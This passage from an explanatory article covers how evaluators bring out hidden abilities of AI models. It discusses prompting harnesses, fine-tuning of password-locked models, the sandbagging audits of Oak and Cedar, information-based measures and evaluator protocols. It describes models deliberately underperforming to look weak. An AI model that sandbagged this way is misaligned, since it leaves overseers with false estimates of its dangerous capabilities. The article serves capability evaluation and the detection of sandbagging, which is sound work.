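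Some harnesses give a model extra abilities. In a third set-up, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote programs to solve mazes and predict patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

### Fine-tuning when no prompt works

Finding the right harness for Astra required knowing how OpenAI's models handle their reasoning. Fine-tuning requires less such knowledge, because the tester only has to show the model examples of good answers. Training then adjusts the model internally to produce such answers, so the tester doesn't need to know which prompt would have had the same effect.

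To measure how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues made models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned each model on prompts without the password and measured how close its accuracy came to the level it had reached with the password.

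For programming and mathematics, where answers are long, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one shows only one letter. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when the researchers had locked each branch with a different password.

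Fine-tuning was less successful in several conditions:

- When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their ceiling, however many examples they saw.
- In a task that asked for explanations of errors in code, the models never reached the ceiling, probably because they could not imitate the reference explanations well.
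- Examples from a subject outside the locked set did little to restore the locked abilities.
- Reward training often worked without demonstrations, but it worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because it almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

DeepSeek's reward training had the same limitation. Weak demonstrations are also a problem in real evaluations. Greenblatt and colleagues mention tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they consider the conclusions weaker for that reason.

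These models had learned from human text, and a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to undo, so the researchers also trained 18-million-parameter transformers from random weights on strings of digits. Each problem named two functions and gave four digits, and the model had to write the result of the first function and then the result of the second. For example, given 1 6 1 8, it might write 0 9 0 7 and then 0 0 7 9. Without the password, half of the 32 functions left the digits unchanged.

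When the lock was part of the original training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples as when the researchers added it afterwards, but the number was still small. This is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can bring out hidden abilities in a system trained without human text, although the task was very simple.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, repeated the test with larger models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team made five models, including two versions of Llama 3.3 70B that did worse on some tests than they could have, and another team tried to identify those two. Prompting did not reliably restore their full performance, but training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored it in both.

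Whether a demonstration helped could depend on which task it came from. One of the two models, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking problems, and training it on reasoning or programming problems did not improve its hacking. The other, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and a demonstration from one usually improved the rest. A tester who doesn't know where a model underperforms can't tell in advance whether it is like Oak or Cedar.

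Taylor and colleagues also warn that demonstrations written by another model could disrupt the distinctive style of a reasoning-trained model. Worked examples in a prompt seemed to disrupt Mathstral's style, and fine-tuning makes such a change permanent.

### Does fine-tuning teach the ability?

If a model improves after fine-tuning, it may have learned the ability from the examples. In Taylor's results, for example, one demonstration raised most models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always made the same replies, because they only had to repeat the winning moves. On the hacking problems, a demonstration raised Oak's score by 36 points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. Removing the lock can't explain the other 23 points, which must come from something the example taught or from an ability that the password had not brought out either.

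The type of training doesn't show whether a model gained a new ability or became better at using one it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) rejects the common view that fine-tuning on examples elicits abilities while reinforcement learning creates them. The examples can be the model's own filtered answers or come from a stronger model, and a gain in accuracy doesn't show which were used. Yue's pass@k experiments even suggested the reverse, with a stronger model's solutions adding more than reinforcement learning did.

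Better evidence comes from how much a model has to absorb before it improves. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure this in bits. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/8, the answer costs −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. The researchers add up the cost of each training answer just before the model learns from it, then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

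EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L(θ*).

Here ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model before training on that example, n is the number of examples, and L(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on test questions. The difference, called excess description length, estimates how much useful information the model learned from the examples.

Suppose two models start at 3 bits per answer and finish at 0.5 after training on 1,000 examples. If the first drops to 0.5 after a single example, its excess description length is 2.5 bits. If the second improves steadily over the whole set, its excess description length is about 1,250 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model probably had the ability already.

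*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several families of language models and found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited the number of parameters that training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

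However, improvement from a small amount of information doesn't prove elicitation. Donoway and colleagues show that learning an answer format produces its own early improvement, separate from any gain in ability, and that one example can rule out many possible rules at once. The tic-tac-toe demonstration was short but contained the whole solution. The case for elicitation is stronger when the improvement extends to problems that the examples could not have explained, as it did across the branches of mathematics, or when poor examples help. Fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy on two of Greenblatt's four tasks, though there was little to learn from those answers.

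### What evaluators ask for

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI tells its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and fix egregious failures before drawing conclusions. It also tells them to use tools properly, try every prompting technique that might help, including chain-of-thought prompting, and report negative results as well as positive ones. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have.

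METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an example protocol for evaluating risks from autonomous systems. METR (2024) suggests that its elicitation guidelines could be useful in any evaluation that depends on what a model can do. The guidelines are part of METR's *autonomy evals guide*, which also covers how to estimate capabilities when elicitation may be incomplete and how to check that the results are meaningful. The guide also warns that an evaluator who wrongly dismisses real failures as faults in the set-up will overestimate the model's capabilities.

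Evaluators often need the developer's help to follow such guidance. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide what outside evaluators need into access to the model, information about it and time. They propose three levels, and the table lists the parts most relevant to elicitation.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
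|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought or a version that doesn't refuse requests | System prompt, available tools and the subjects covered in fine-tuning |
| 2 | Also token probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Also sampling settings and the methods used in internal tests |
| 3 | Also internal activations and gradients | Also the make-up of the training data and the design of the software around the model |

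The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack time to build new tests or repeat failed ones, so their elicitation can be shallow.

### Whether testing from outside is enough

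Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer could use prompts alone to support a claim that a model can't do something. The developer first trains a version of the model to help with every request, then lists the reasons it might still underperform, such as an aversion to harmful tasks, imitation of human limits or a deliberate attempt to look weak. Next, the developer argues that the training removed most of these reasons and that the rest are unlikely. Redwood thought that models at the time were not capable enough to underperform selectively on purpose, and that prompting would then be enough.

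Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful. A tester can sample only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which elicitation techniques the tester chooses. They cite studies in which methods that alter a model's internal state uncovered dangerous abilities that ordinary testing had missed. They argue that more information or time can't fully replace deeper access, because some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from outside.

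Deeper access has drawbacks for developers. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and evaluators who fine-tune a model may learn how to get past its safeguards. Supervising them also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, on-site testing and confidentiality agreements can probably manage these risks, but some of the technical tools they discuss are not yet efficient enough for large models.

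Much of the disagreement disappears once a claim specifies whether an ability is present or absent. Testing from outside can be enough to show that an ability exists. Astra, for example, scored higher under different settings, and testers didn't need access to its weights to show this. Showing that an ability is absent takes more evidence, and the most useful addition is fine-tuning access, because fine-tuning depends less on guessing the right prompt.

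### An order of attempts without human text

For a system that never learned from human text, a tester can begin with the input format used in its training. The tester may be able to work this out from logged inputs, the vocabulary or the shape of the input layer. Even details that seem irrelevant can matter. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, solved none of its 400 puzzles when it received the wrong identifier. The tester should also include some problems that the system is known to handle. If the system fails those as well, the set-up is probably wrong and the results can't be used to judge its ability. If it solves them but fails the new task, the tester has learned only that the system's default behaviour doesn't include the ability.

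The tester next allows more computation, through extra updates, a longer output or a pause before acting, which helped the Sokoban agent. This test comes early because it leaves the system unchanged and supplies no new information about the task. If performance doesn't improve, the network as it stands can't use the extra time, but it may still have useful knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, can't keep computing by itself, so a tester who stopped here would have missed everything that search adds to its play.

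Search around the system can put such knowledge to use. With an exact simulator, the tester can use the network to guide a search through a tree of possible actions. With only a way of checking answers, the tester can sample many and keep any that pass. If every sample fails, the tester can put an upper limit on the system's success rate. By the formula for pass@k, n attempts will all fail only about 5% of the time if the success rate is 3/n. After 256 failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate on that problem is below about 1.2%, but only for that way of sampling. A success needs a control, because a strong search may solve the problem without the network's help. If an untrained network does as well in the same search, the success is due to the search.

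Fine-tuning comes last because it changes the system and may teach it the task. Human demonstrations could be poor training data, since Redwood Research points out that a model may do better with strategies unlike a person's. It also points out that ordinary training may fail to converge in networks that repeat their computation many times. Training on solutions from a search program, or rewarding the system's own successes, may work better. To check whether fine-tuning taught the task, the tester can train a new network of the same design on the same examples. If the new network learns as quickly as the original, the original probably learned the ability from the examples.

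The meaning of a failure at this stage depends on how training went. If the system never learned to reproduce the demonstrations, or never earned a reward, the tester has learned about the training method and little about the system. If it learned the examples but still fails new problems of the same kind, and its known abilities do respond to similar training, the ability is probably absent. That conclusion holds only for the amount of training, the tools and the computation that the tester tried and, as Oak's hacking score illustrates, only for the tasks used in training.
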